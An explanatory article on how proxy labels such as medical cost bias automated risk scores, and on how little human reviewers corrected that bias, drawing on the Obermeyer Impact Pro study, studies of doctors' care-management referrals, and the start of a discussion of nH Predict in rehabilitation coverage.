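# Whether human review corrects bias from proxy labels in automated decision scores

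## Proxy labels, scores and what a reviewer would have to do

Hospitals, insurers, courts and welfare agencies use statistical models to sort large numbers of people. A model takes what an organisation has on file about someone, such as diagnoses, past bills or earlier arrests, and turns it into a number. Organisations use these numbers to help decide which patients get extra nursing, which insurance claims an investigator opens, and which defendants go home before trial. Often a person reviews the number before the decision is made, and laws and company policies treat that person as the safeguard against the model's errors.

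Some of those errors start before anyone builds the model. Developers need past cases with known outcomes, but often nobody recorded the outcome that matters. A hospital's records may show what each patient cost but not how much care each patient needed, so the developers train the model to predict cost. If the hospital spent less on some patients than on others who were just as ill, the predictions reproduce that gap. A reviewer might correct this, but might also approve the result without noticing the problem, or never see the patients it harmed.

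### Targets, labels and scores

The target is the thing a decision is really about, such as a patient's need for care. The proxy label is the outcome recorded for each past case, which a model learns to predict in place of the target. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write Y* for the target and Y for the proxy label. They pair, for example, medical need with the cost of medical care, recidivism with re-arrest, and creditworthiness with loan default. The score is the number or rank the model gives a new case. It predicts Y, even when its name suggests that it predicts Y*.

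The reviewer is the person who sees the score and can accept or change the decision it suggests. An override is a decision that differs from the one the score suggests. The default is what happens if the reviewer does nothing.

Label bias is the error that arises when the proxy label differs from the target by different amounts for different groups. If bills differed from need only at random, and in the same way for everyone, a model of bills would still be a useful guide to need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves a version of this, showing that when label and target differ only by independent random noise, more information about a person generally improves predictions of both. That guarantee does not hold when the error is systematic.

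A proxy label is easy to confuse with a proxy feature, which is an input that stands in for something else. A postcode can stand in for race because people of different races often live in different places. Label bias concerns what the model predicts, and it can be present even when there is nothing wrong with the inputs. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an employer that wants to find good employees and trains a model to predict performance reviews. The model can pass standard fairness tests even if managers mark some groups down unfairly, because the tests compare its predictions with the reviews, which are wrong in the same direction. Fawkes and colleagues judged that 69% of 14 datasets commonly used to test fairness methods had a proxy-label problem.

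### Equal scores, unequal need

A little algebra shows how a score can be right about its label and wrong about its target. Suppose that spending on a patient in group g is

spending = k_g × need

where k_g is the number of dollars the health system spends per unit of need in that group. A group whose members have more trouble getting to a doctor will have a lower k.

A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, write the condition for White and Black patients as

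E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

where R is the risk score, Y is the outcome and E means the average. The choice of Y is open, and everything turns on it. With spending as Y, the condition may hold exactly. Now divide by k to get need. Among people with a score of s dollars,

average need in group g = s / k_g

so the two groups can have equal need at equal scores only if k is the same for both. Otherwise the group with the lower k is sicker at every score, by the ratio of the two k's.

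Take invented figures. The health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A and $1,500 on patients in group B, and a care programme admits anyone with predicted spending of $9,000 or more. A patient from A reaches the threshold at 4.5 conditions (9,000 / 2,000) and a patient from B at 6 (9,000 / 1,500). For whole numbers of conditions, the programme works like this:

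| Conditions | Group A: predicted spending | Group B: predicted spending |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8,000, not admitted | $6,000, not admitted |
| 5 | $10,000, admitted | $7,500, not admitted |
| 6 | $12,000, admitted | $9,000, admitted |
| 7 | $14,000, admitted | $10,500, admitted |

The patient from B with five conditions is wrongly left out, while an equally ill patient from A gets in. This disparity (a difference between groups in decisions or errors) does not reflect a difference in need.

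Every prediction in the table is perfectly accurate about spending, so a better model would not help. Guerdan and colleagues recommend a similar thought experiment, the "Oracle Test", from earlier work on child welfare scores. It involves imagining a model that predicts the proxy without error and asking what concerns remain. Experience will not reveal the problem either, because at the end of the year the patient from B with five conditions has cost $7,500, just as the model predicted. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes bias from mismeasured proxies as harder to detect than other kinds, and this match between prediction and outcome is one reason.

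Suppose a reviewer sees only the patients above the threshold and can remove those who seem not to need the programme. However careful the reviewer is, they can't add the patient from B with five conditions, because that patient is not on the list. They can make the two groups equal only by removing patients from A who have five conditions, which takes care away from people who need it.

When a high score brings a burden instead of help, the people harmed by label bias are above the threshold, so the reviewer sees their cases and can overrule the score. Suppose a score predicts arrest as a stand-in for crime. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents get higher scores for the same behaviour. Reviewing only the selected cases is therefore a much more promising remedy for fraud flags and detention recommendations than for scores that ration help.

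### Why deleting race does not repair the label

A common response to a biased score is to take race out of the inputs. Whether this does anything depends on what is left.

Suppose the only remaining input is what each patient cost last year. Patients who cost $9,000 have an average of 4.5 conditions in group A and six in group B. If their health is stable, the model predicts $9,000 for all of them. The gap of 1.5 conditions is unchanged because it was already in the cost data, and the model reproduces it without any information about patients' groups.

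Deleting inputs can sometimes help. Suppose instead that the model's only input besides group is an accurate count of conditions. With group included, the model predicts $10,000 for a patient from A with five conditions and $7,500 for a patient from B with the same number. Without group, it predicts the same amount for both, somewhere between those figures, and ranking patients by predicted spending also ranks them by need.

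Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found a similar effect in a synthetic version of real hospital data. They trained two models to predict future medical costs. One used everything available at the time of the decision, and the other used only current health, leaving out past spending and demographics such as race, sex and age. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model enrolled more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients. Their general rule is to leave out an input if, given the other inputs, its correlations with the label and with the target have opposite signs.

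The rule is hard to apply because the second correlation involves the target, which the developer lacks. Removing inputs also leaves the model predicting cost. A count of conditions is accurate only for people who have been examined. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that underdiagnosis affects medical data where care is poor or hard to reach. In those cases, the "current health" columns understate need for the same patients as the bills do.

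### Other ways a label can miss its target

Spending that understates need is an example of what Guerdan and colleagues call outcome measurement error. They use causal diagrams, which draw an arrow from each cause to its effect, to trace how past decisions and outcomes enter the training data. Four further problems appear when the decision affects the outcome, as it does in most public services.

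- Intervention effects: the earlier decision changed the outcome. A patient who got weekly nursing visits stayed out of hospital, so the record shows a cheap patient. A model that takes the record at face value will give a low score to the next patient like that one, who has no nurse yet.
- Selective labels: the outcome exists only for people who received one of the possible decisions. A court learns whether released defendants come back for trial. It learns nothing of the kind about defendants it kept in jail.
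- Selection bias: earlier decision-makers chose cases by their characteristics, so some groups are over- or under-represented among the outcomes on record.
- Confounding: something that nobody recorded influenced both the earlier decision and the outcome. A social worker may have opened a case because of what a caller said on the phone, and the same facts may have affected what happened to the child.

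Guerdan and colleagues call all five "target variable bias". The best reason to have a human reviewer is that a person can learn facts a model cannot, like the content of that phone call. But if earlier staff acted on such facts, the facts also confounded the data behind the score, and standard statistical corrections cannot fully remove their influence.

### What correction requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that to oversee a system effectively, a person needs causal power (an action that makes a difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Applied to label bias, these conditions become five requirements.

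1. The case reaches the reviewer. In the worked example, the patient from B with five conditions has to appear on somebody's screen. Some programmes do arrange this, as when a health system refers patients with middling scores to their own doctors.

2. The reviewer has evidence of need that the score lacks. An examination or a conversation with the patient's family may supply it. Rereading the file that produced the score will usually not.

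3. The reviewer knows which way the score errs. A doctor who finds one patient sicker than the score implies may put it down to ordinary scatter. To lean consistently towards patients from B, the doctor has to know that $7,500 of predicted spending means more illness in B than in A, and feedback about spending will never teach that.

4. The reviewer has time and authority. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", where a person can seem to intervene but makes no real difference. They also point out that staff who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand, and that someone with two jobs, such as a manager who must both guard against unfairness and invite only the best candidates, may have reasons not to act.

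5. The reviewer adds no bias of their own. This need not involve ill will. A reviewer who reads few past appointments as a sign of good health makes the same mistake as the score.

All five conditions have to hold for the same case. If each held four times out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold together about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The real rates are unknown and the conditions are surely not independent, but a review process can look adequate at each step and still miss most of the errors.

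Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a way to make the second requirement precise. They define the value of a piece of information as the most it could reduce the expected loss from a decision, if someone used it perfectly. Write v(A) for the value of the machine's output alone and v(A, H) for its value together with what the human knows. Then the most a reviewer can add to a score is

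v(A, H) − v(A)

which is zero for a reviewer who knows nothing relevant beyond the score. (Amin and colleagues mostly study the opposite quantity, what the machine adds to the human.) People can also fall short of this maximum, or even do worse with the machine's output than without it, by counting the same evidence twice. A doctor sees a low score and a thin medical file and takes them as two signs of good health. But the low score came from the thin file, and the file may be thin because the patient could not get an appointment.

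Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to overlook what the machine misses, despite available evidence against it. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition from psychology in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". If a reviewer approves a wrong score because they have no other information, the problem is missing evidence, which training in scepticism would not supply. A reviewer who approves it with the patient's test results open in another window may well show automation bias. Sterz and colleagues add that the tendency is especially likely with systems that work reliably, because it is then rational to attend to other things. A score with label bias can look very reliable because its predictions of spending keep proving correct.

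### Better than the score, or better than people?

A claim that human review "works" can be based on either of two comparisons. An agency can compare the score plus a reviewer with the score alone to learn whether the reviewer improves decisions, or with people working without a score to learn whether introducing the score was a good idea.

Reviewed decisions can be less biased than doctors' unaided decisions but more biased than the score alone. Suppose we measure bias by how many more conditions a patient from B needs than a patient from A to get into the programme. The gap is 2 when doctors choose patients unaided, 1.5 when the score decides alone, and 1.75 when doctors review the score. The agency can truthfully announce that the new system narrowed the gap, but the reviewers widened it, and the programme would have been fairer without them. To find out whether review corrects a biased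 score, we need to compare the reviewed decisions with those made by the score alone.

Research on human-AI teams suggests that this pattern is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled experiments that mostly used older, non-generative systems, which are closer to risk scores than chatbots are. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations ("human augmentation"), but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.23 (no "human-AI synergy"). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of the two. The shortfall rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself, and results varied widely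 between experiments.

Comparing human review with the score alone is difficult in real institutions, because they seldom let a score decide unaided. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proposes randomising which cases reach the official with a recommendation attached. Researchers can then estimate the difference in error rates between officials with and without recommendations. For the score alone, the same experiment gives only a range of possible values, because nobody sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, a problem known as selective labels. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, also compares human decisions without a score, human decisions with one, and the score alone.

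Even a well-run comparison needs a standard for what counts as a correct decision, and that standard is usually the recorded label. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on human-AI decisions and found that 66 treated the label as the target and gave the human no information that the model lacked. When the label is biased, this can make a reviewer's corrections look like errors. Suppose a reviewer finds the patient from B with five conditions and admits them. The patient then costs $7,500, below the threshold of $9,000, so a study that judges decisions against spending will record the override as a mistake.

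## A US care programme that predicted cost instead of illness

To find out whether doctors correct a score that predicts spending, researchers need to know how ill the patients were as well as how much their care cost. Obermeyer and colleagues had both kinds of record for almost 50,000 patients of a large academic hospital in the United States. They also had the scores, the data used to produce them, and a list of the patients who enrolled in the care programme. Companies that sell such software seldom give outsiders this much data. The study measures label bias in detail and, in a single table near the end, measures much more roughly how the doctors' review affected it.

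### The programme and its score

The hospital ran a "high-risk care management" programme for patients with complicated health problems. Such programmes offer dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments in the hope of preventing emergencies. Places are expensive, so health systems buy software to identify candidates. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

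Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the product, but news reports soon identified it as Impact Pro, from Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reported that New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the company on 25 October 2019, within a day or so of the study's publication. They told it to show that the software was not discriminatory or stop using it.

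The study covered patients from 2013 to 2015 whose care came under risk-based contracts, in which a health system bears part of the cost when patients need more treatment than expected. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White with no other race or ethnicity. The software scored people again each year, so most of the analysis uses patient-years, of which there were 11,929 for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. The average age was about 51. Commercial plans insured 71% of the patients, and Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers older people, insured the rest.

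The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the next year. Ziad Obermeyer, the study's lead author, said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost is an appealing label because it sums up many health needs in one number, is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning.

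The hospital then sorted patients by where their score ranked.

- Above the 97th percentile, the system identified them for the programme automatically.
- From the 55th percentile up to the 97th, it referred them to their primary care doctor, who received information from their medical records and claims and had to consider whether the programme would help.
- Below the 55th percentile, nobody got a prompt to consider them at all.

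The programme's cut-offs put more than half of the patients in the lowest band, where a doctor's review could not help them. Patients in the top band were identified automatically, but this did not guarantee them a place. About 3% of patient-years were above the 97th percentile, but patients were enrolled in only 1.3% of all patient-years. Even if every enrolled patient had come from the top band, more than half of that band would have been left out. Doctors' choices and administrative rules therefore affected who got in at every score, including the highest.

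### Right about cost, wrong about illness

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only spending would have found differences of about 3% and 4% and probably judged the software fair.

An auditor who checked illness would have found that at the 97th percentile, where automatic identification began, Black patients had 26% more active chronic conditions than White patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. The dollars spent per unit of need, k in the earlier algebra, were lower for Black patients.

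Diagnosis counts can understate need too, but Obermeyer and colleagues also looked at blood tests and vital signs. Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier clinical research, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that these gaps correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively. These measurements still depend on someone ordering the test, but they depend much less than diagnosis counts do on how a doctor labels a patient.

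The researchers also checked whether the programme had already improved the health of enrolled patients, and ruled out a large effect.

The bias was not peculiar to one hospital. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. (The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that mixed health with cost, which removed most of this excess.)

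UnitedHealth replied publicly that the study had confirmed the model to be "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This is accurate but does not answer the criticism. An Optum spokesman went further in the magazine Undark's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?*, blaming "one health system's incorrect use" of a tool meant for modelling costs. Obermeyer answered that everyone knew the tool predicted cost but used it to predict risk anyway.

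The evidence favours Obermeyer. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used products of this kind by how well they predicted cost, and health systems were buying them to find patients for care programmes. Optum itself told the journal Nature that the cost model was "one of many data elements intended to be used to select patients", so it is hard to see how selecting patients with it could be a misuse.

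### Why equally ill patients cost different amounts

Black patients in the study cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, but they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific illnesses. So differences in which illnesses people had seem to explain roughly a third of the $1,801 gap.

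The two groups also received different kinds of care. Black patients had lower costs than White patients for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. They averaged more emergency visits a year (0.35 against 0.19) but fewer outpatient visits (4.31 against 4.94). This is roughly consistent with Black patients getting less treatment early and more in a crisis.

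The study suggested two broad causes, based on earlier research rather than its own measurements. The first is poverty, which can keep even insured people from getting care because they live far from a clinic, lack transport, cannot leave work or children, or do not know when a symptom needs attention. The second is race itself, through discrimination or the relationship between patient and doctor. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black primary care provider took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White one. Other studies have found that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive their pain differently.

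The second set of causes weakens the case for relying on doctors to correct the score. Suppose a doctor underestimates a patient's pain and does not refer them to a specialist. The patient's spending falls, and so does their score the next year. The same doctor may then have to judge whether the score is too low. A doctor with different habits might well catch the mistake, but the reviewer in this programme was the patient's own primary care physician, whose earlier decisions had helped determine the patient's costs.

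The spending gap may not run in the same direction everywhere. *Racial differences in healthcare expenditures for prevalent multimorbidity combinations in the USA* looked at charges from 2016 and 2017 for people with common combinations of illnesses. Total charges were highest for African Americans, averaging $78,544 among those aged 45 to 64, and African American race predicted higher charges in a model that also included diagnoses, hospital and region. This does not overturn the finding about Impact Pro, because hospital charges usually differ from what insurers pay and hospital data leave out care that people were unable to get. But a health system should measure the gap in its own data before telling reviewers which way to adjust scores.

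### The label experiment and the 46.5% figure

If the label caused the bias, changing the label should change who gets a high score. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by building three models the same way, using a random two-thirds of the data and excluding race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers then ranked the remaining third of the data by each model and looked at everyone at or above the 97th percentile.

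| Label the model predicted | Black share of highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The health system would have predicted spending less accurately, since the group selected for illness accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%, but it would have reached more of the illness. The change did not require giving the model information about race or adjusting its output afterwards.

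The study's better-known figure comes from its abstract, which says that remedying the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) reported 46.5% as the proportion to expect "if the algorithm were unbiased". A better model almost certainly could not achieve that share, although Nature's wording implies that it could.

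The figure comes from a simulation. NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary from the study's funder, describes the steps. The simulation starts with the patients above the 97th percentile, of whom 17.7% were Black. It compares a White patient just above the line with a Black patient just below it, and swaps them if the Black patient has more chronic conditions. This repeats until the next White patient to leave and the next Black patient to enter are equally ill. The group above the line is then 46.5% Black.

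A real predictor could not match this result, for two reasons. The procedure uses the number of conditions that patients turned out to have, whereas a model has to predict that number from the previous year's data. The procedure also swaps patients in one direction only, so a very sick White patient with a low score never gets a place, though a model that ranked everyone by illness would admit that patient. Even a perfect forecast of chronic conditions might therefore produce a much lower Black share. The study's own illness model, which had to predict illness and ranked everyone together, produced a Black share of 26.7%.

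The simulation is still a useful measure of the gap. About 3,000 patient-years were above the line. They included about one in 22 of all Black patient-years in the real ranking and about one in nine in the simulation. But the simulation would be an unfair standard for judging doctors, since no one can pick patients using diagnoses that have not been made yet.

### How much the doctors corrected

Optum's main defence was that doctors made the final decision. It told Nature that the study's conclusion was misleading because patient selection was supposed to draw on other information, "including, most importantly, the doctor's expertise". A spokesman quoted in PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* said the tools should never replace a doctor's knowledge of individual patients.

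Obermeyer and colleagues could check this because they knew who had enrolled. They compared the group that enrolled with four hypothetical groups of the same size.

In the first, they kept the real enrolment rate at each percentile of the score but picked the patients at random. If 5% of patients at a percentile had enrolled, they picked a random 5% of that group. This shows what the programme would have looked like if doctors had chosen at random among patients with the same score.

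In the second, they again kept the number of places at each percentile but gave them to the patients whom the model from the label experiment predicted would have the most chronic conditions. This shows how much an attentive reviewer could have achieved without changing how many people were taken at each score. In the other two, they ignored the original score and gave all the places either to the patients with the highest predicted cost or to those with the most predicted conditions.

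| How patients got a place | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Real enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with the same score | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| By predicted illness among patients with the same score | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| By highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| By worst predicted illness | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Random picks would have produced a programme that was 18.3% Black, and picks by predicted illness one that was 26.9% Black. The real figure was 19.2%. The share of the gap that the doctors closed is therefore

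(19.2 − 18.3) / (26.9 − 18.3) = 0.9 / 8.6 ≈ 0.10

or about a tenth.

Doctors may not have closed even a tenth of the gap. The paper gives P = 0.83 for the difference between 19.2% and 18.3%, so chance alone would usually produce a difference at least that large. The standard errors reported for the two figures are only 0.3 percentage points each, which would imply a much smaller P, so the table is inconsistent. A rough calculation also suggests that the difference could be due to chance. Enrolment covered about 1,300 patient-years, of which about 250 belonged to Black patients. A share of 19.2% would then have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.9-point difference. The data are compatible with doctors having closed about a third of the gap or having slightly widened it.

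The paper's description of its sample gives the Black share of the programme as 18.2%, perhaps because it counts patients there and patient-years in the later table. By that figure, the doctors did no better than random selection. The paper says that doctors "do redress a small part of the algorithm's bias", which is a firmer claim than these numbers support.

Human review looks slightly better when the real programme is compared with the score alone. If the hospital had filled its places by predicted cost only, 17.2% of the patients would have been Black. After review and enrolment, the share was 2 percentage points higher, about a sixth of the 12-point gap between selection by cost and selection by illness. This comparison is closer to what an agency needs to judge whether review improves on a score. But the 17.2% comes from the researchers' own cost model, tested on a third of the data,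 so some of the 2 points may come from differences between the models.

The last column of the table is in some ways stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on race. The patients doctors enrolled had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, against 3.4% for patients picked at random. If doctors had been using their knowledge to find the sicker patients at each score, the enrolled patients' share would have been higher. Selecting patients by predicted illness would have raised it to 6.4%.

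The illness model worked from data that the health system already held. To correct a score, a reviewer usually needs evidence that the score lacks, but here much of that evidence was in the patient's file, in the list of diagnoses. The software had used those diagnoses to predict cost, and a reviewer who used them to judge how ill the patient was could have reached a different conclusion.

Factors other than doctors' judgement could have produced these results. Enrolment depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they had been continuously insured. The small rise to 19.2% may have had nothing to do with doctors if Black patients were more likely to meet these rules, or may understate how much doctors corrected if Black patients were less likely to meet them. The hospital did not randomise anything, so we cannot compare these doctors with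 a group who worked without the score, or separate their decisions from administrative obstacles. The results also come from a single health system, whereas the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data.

The study also did not measure whether the doctors knew about the bias. It seems unlikely that they did, since the researchers found it by accident while studying something else, according to Nature. The table therefore describes review by doctors who had no particular reason to suspect that the score erred in one direction. Doctors might have chosen differently if they had been told that Black patients were likely to have about a quarter more chronic illness than White patients with the same score, but the study's data cannot show whether they would have.

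### What doctors see and what they look for

Two studies of a similar programme help explain why review might leave the illness gap almost unchanged. Both come from Partners HealthCare, a Massachusetts hospital group that also used Impact Pro, and one was led by Christine Vogeli, a co-author of Obermeyer's. The Partners programme may not be the one in the Science paper, which does not name its hospital and describes somewhat different rules.

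*Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management* (Vogeli and colleagues, 2016) describes software that searched the claims of 63,629 Medicare patients in 2013 and flagged 12% of them. The software required a minimum predicted cost score, then looked for particular combinations of illness and past treatment. After some administrative checks, the patients' own practices received the lists. Doctors could see each patient's chronic conditions, use of care and scores.

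The reviewers judged 86.3% of the patients on the lists to be at high risk and referred 77.2% of those to the programme, so about a third of the listed patients were not referred. Every override removed a patient, because the review took place, as Vogeli and colleagues put it, "within the boundaries of a pre-selected list".

Doctors were more likely to call patients high-risk if they were very old, had been in hospital at least twice in the past year, had spent a month or longer in a skilled nursing facility, or had visited the doctor more often. Hospital stays and frequent visits are signs of illness, but they are also signs of having received care, and they raise spending. A doctor who relies on them will tend to miss the same people as the cost score.

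Among patients they considered high-risk, however, doctors based referrals less on clinical need and more on circumstances. They referred 81% to 82% of those who lived in areas where more than a tenth of residents were poor, compared with 77.2% overall. Poverty is one of the likely reasons spending understates need, so this is evidence that doctors sometimes adjust in the right direction without being told to.

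In *Clinician Considerations When Selecting High-Risk Patients for Care Management*, Haime, Hong and colleagues (2015) interviewed 20 pairs of clinicians, each a primary care doctor and a nurse care manager, about how they chose patients for care management. Every pair considered the patient's home and social life, and 85% considered whether the patient could understand medical instructions and find their way around the health system. Insurance claims contain almost none of this information, so the reviewers knew relevant things about patients that were missing from the score.

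Doctors were deciding who would benefit rather than who was sickest. They took some patients off the list because a transplant clinic or a cancer centre was already looking after them. Such choices might explain why enrolled patients in the Science study accounted for 2.9% of all costs, while patients picked at random at the same scores accounted for 4.4%. Doctors may have thought the programme could help patients with expensive specialist care the least.

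The best defence of the doctors is that illness is only a rough guide to who will benefit from a nurse's phone calls. A doctor who passes over a patient with six well-managed conditions for one with four and nobody at home may be making a good decision, but the table above would count it as a failure to find illness. This would also explain the racial result only if the extra illness among Black patients brought little or no extra benefit from the programme. Nothing in these studies suggests that, and the reported barriers to care give some reason to expect the opposite. Settling the matter would take data on how much different patients gained from enrolling, which none of the three studies has.

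A patient's chance of a careful review at Partners also depended heavily on which practice they attended. After adjusting for differences between patients, Vogeli and colleagues found that practices called from 36% to 99% of their listed patients high-risk, and referred from 18% to 96%. The researchers excluded 788 patients, about a fifth of those on the lists, because their practices had marked everybody the same way. Some of those practices may have had good reasons, but others probably treated the list as paperwork.

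### Selection by doctors in later programmes

Reviewers can also introduce disparities. Wang, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *When the Process Is the Problem*, followed patients through the care management programme at Mass General Brigham, formerly Partners HealthCare, and found differences by race, ethnicity or language at every stage. Mass General Research Institute's *Addressing racial, ethnic and language disparities in care management* (2023) gives the figures. An algorithm identified some 23,000 candidates between 2015 and 2018, and doctors then chose among them. After adjustment for medical and social risk, the odds that a doctor would select a patient were 26% lower for Asian patients than for White patients, and 21% lower for Spanish speakers than for English speakers.

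The result for Spanish speakers contrasts with interviews from a few years earlier, in which clinicians told Haime and colleagues that patients with linguistic or cultural barriers were especially likely to benefit. The clinicians may have believed this, but a busy doctor may still find it easier to refer someone who can talk to the nurse without an interpreter, or may know less about a patient after a shorter conversation. The study did not establish the reason for the gap, and unrecorded differences in need or in patients' wishes could account for some of it.

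Disparities continued after selection. Among those who enrolled, Asian patients had 50% lower odds of having a care plan, and Hispanic or Latino patients had 31% lower odds. Priscilla Wang, who led the study, concluded that algorithms can be biased but that referral by staff "could still introduce bias differently". The gaps in selection, reported for Asian patients and Spanish speakers, show that a review meant to add human knowledge can leave out people whom the software had found. They are not evidence that doctors worsened the cost label's bias against Black patients.

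A study at Penn Medicine, in Philadelphia, comes closest to observing directly how clinicians review Black patients' scores. Medicare's Comprehensive Primary Care Plus payment scheme required practices to score their patients' risk and let clinicians adjust the scores. *Clinical Acumen or Biased Clinicians?* (Crane-Droesch, Hanish and colleagues, 2022) used records of about 106,000 patients to compare how the same clinician adjusted scores for Black and White patients who had the same algorithmic score.

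Clinicians were 1.4 percentage points less likely to review a Black patient's score than a White patient's, but when they did, they raised it slightly more. Black patients were also 0.5 percentage points more likely to enrol in long-term care management, a noticeable difference because the programme took only a few per cent of patients.

These findings are more encouraging than the Science study's, but they do not establish that the Penn score, which came from electronic health records, understated Black patients' needs. It is therefore unclear whether the upward adjustments corrected an error or, if they did, how much of it they removed. All the effects were small, and unmeasured differences between patients could have produced them.

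Enrolment was associated with whether a clinician had reviewed the patient at all, but was unrelated to how far the clinician moved the score. Looking at a patient's file may have reminded clinicians that the programme existed, or they may have opened the files of patients they already meant to enrol. If the first explanation is right, a health system would help overlooked patients more by getting clinicians to open their files than by helping clinicians adjust the score more precisely. This would matter for Black patients, whose files clinicians opened a little less often.

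None of this shows that patients would do better if doctors chose without a score. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that audits of algorithms should always include a comparison with human decisions. In his unpublished comparisons from public health, criminal justice and education, the algorithms were biased, but the people were more biased. Before the Impact Pro study, Shadmi and Freund (2013) had warned in *Targeting patients for multimorbid care management interventions* that referral by doctors could be as inequitable as prediction from past use of care, because doctors tend to refer patients they know well or happen to notice.

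Doctors who choose freely at least choose different patients. *Comparison of Provider and Plan-Based Targeting Strategies for Disease Management* (2015) compared the patients whom medical practices picked for care management with those whom a health plan picked from claims. The practices targeted 38% of patients and the plan 16%, but only 7% met both criteria. If a health system lets doctors work only from the software's list, it misses most of the patients they would have picked on their own. Neither this comparison nor the Science study measured whether those patients would include more of the people with high needs and low bills.

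## Predicted length of stay and the denial of rehabilitation cover

After a broken hip or a stroke, older people often go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, where nurses and therapists work with them every day until they can manage at home. In the United States, most people eligible for Medicare now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers receive a set payment for each member and decide what care to cover. The insurer therefore decides when a patient no longer needs the facility. At UnitedHealthcare, the largest of these insurers, a forecast of the patient's length of stay plays some part in that decision, though the company and its critics disagree about how large a part.

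Human review ought to work better here than in the care programme, where many patients with misleadingly low scores never came to a doctor's attention. When an inpatient's predicted stay is too short, the case reaches a reviewer. The reviewer can get evidence that the forecast lacks, from the patient's chart or from a therapist who knows whether the patient can climb stairs.

### How nH Predict makes a forecast

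The forecasting tool, nH Predict, comes from naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) for several insurers. naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, and a subsidiary of UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Humana, another large insurer, has had a contract with naviHealth since August 2017. According to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, that contract covered an earlier version of the tool called LiveSafe.

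Staff enter facts about a patient, such as age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities, and the software compares the patient with similar people in its records. According to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, reported in The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the database covers six million patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says the tool estimates length of stay, likely gains in function, intensity of therapy, help needed at home and the risk of a return to hospital, and shows where similar patients went when they left. The company calls it a planning aid. A coordinator who knows that a patient will probably go home in two weeks can order a shower rail and arrange nurse visits.

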